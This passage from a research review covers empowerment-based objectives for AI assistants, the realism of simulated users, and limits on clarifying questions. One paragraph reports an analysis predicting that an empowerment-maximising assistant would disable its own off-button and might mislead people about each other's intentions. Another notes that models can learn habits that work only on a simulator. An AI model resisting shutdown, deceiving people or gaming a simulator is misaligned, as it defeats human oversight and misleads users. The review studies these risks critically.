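where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, two options give 0.63 bits of power, six give 1.09 and twenty give only 0.65, because the person often picks the wrong one. The best number is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, here between six and seven. An assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding options.

The measure can also justify asking for confirmation. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1%, asking once raises their ability to get what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because people can also fail to confirm a correct order.

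There is little evidence so far that an assistant can use the measure. In the 2025 work, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way without knowing where the person wanted to go. It succeeded in all five training runs, but only on a tiny grid. Designers must also supply the possible goals and the model of human behaviour, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that errors in these could lead to wishful thinking.

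Their analysis also predicts less welcome behaviour. The assistant would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help, and it might mislead people about each other's intentions if this helped them reach more goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, consider none of these measures a safe objective by itself.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that increases its user's empowerment can reduce a bystander's. Heitzig and Potham address this by adding up people's power in a way that gives priority to those with the least.

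The objection applies less to Empower than to a robot that maximises empowerment directly. Empower learns to complete only what programmers were likely to write anyway, so it has little opportunity to replace useful choices with trivial ones.

### How realistic are simulated users?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both played customers asking the same airline or shop assistant for help with the same 165 tasks. An index from 0 to 100 combines similarity in behaviour, success rates and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

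Simulated users were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start, and when the assistant made a mistake, they quietly changed course where people would have complained. Assistants therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. Models with better general abilities were not reliably more realistic, and models trained specifically to imitate users were often worse.

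GPT-4o-mini, the simulator in CollabLLM, was one of the 31. The table compares its scores with the agreement between groups of people.

| What the measure compares with people | GPT-4o-mini | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 40.6 | 87.4 |
| How they share information | 84.7 | 97.9 |
| Requests for clarification | 70.2 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to mistakes | 73.7 | 93.5 |
| Ratings of the conversation | 75.7 | 97.4 |
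| Difference in success rates (lower is better) | 12.3 points | 8.1 points |

The simulator matches people much more closely in whether tasks succeed than in how it writes or rates a conversation. For CollabLLM, this suggests the task-success part of the reward is more trustworthy than a language model's rating of engagement. But the comparison is indirect, because customer service differs from writing and coding. Similar success rates with one assistant also don't show that the simulator would rank two replies correctly, which is what training requires.

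The participants were crowd workers with a script, so they may have been more patient than customers with a real problem. In that case, the true gap would be larger.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) reaches a more positive conclusion, that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. The two findings are compatible, because a simulator that inflates every assistant's score by the same amount will still rank them correctly. Training with a simulator is riskier than evaluating with one, because a model can learn habits that work only on the simulator, such as asking questions that real users can't answer. The CollabLLM study with 201 people is therefore stronger evidence than any of the simulated gains, including those of the newer method.

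### Limiting the number of questions

If a model has learned to ask too many questions, a developer can limit how many it asks, much as the budget in chess limits overrides. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested this with eight language models on customer-service tasks. They scored the burden on the user as one point per question, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was unnecessary. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human annotators who found one more tiring than the other picked the one with the higher score 75% of the time.

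| Questions allowed | Reduction in burden | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues also report that the limits preserved 86% to 94% of the total reward. Much of that total comes from tasks the models could do without asking anything, which makes these figures look better than those in the last column. Telling a model to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%, far less than a firm limit did.

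The best limit on the number of questions depends on how well the model asks them. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while the newer GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. With an illustrative penalty for taking up the user's attention, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

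These users were also simulated, and the instructions they were given could reverse a result. In a test that limited the assistant to one question, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6-Astra check each proposed question against what the user had already said. The check raised the reward by 11.7 points when simulated users revealed only what the assistant asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions. Nobody yet knows which simulated users behave more like real customers.
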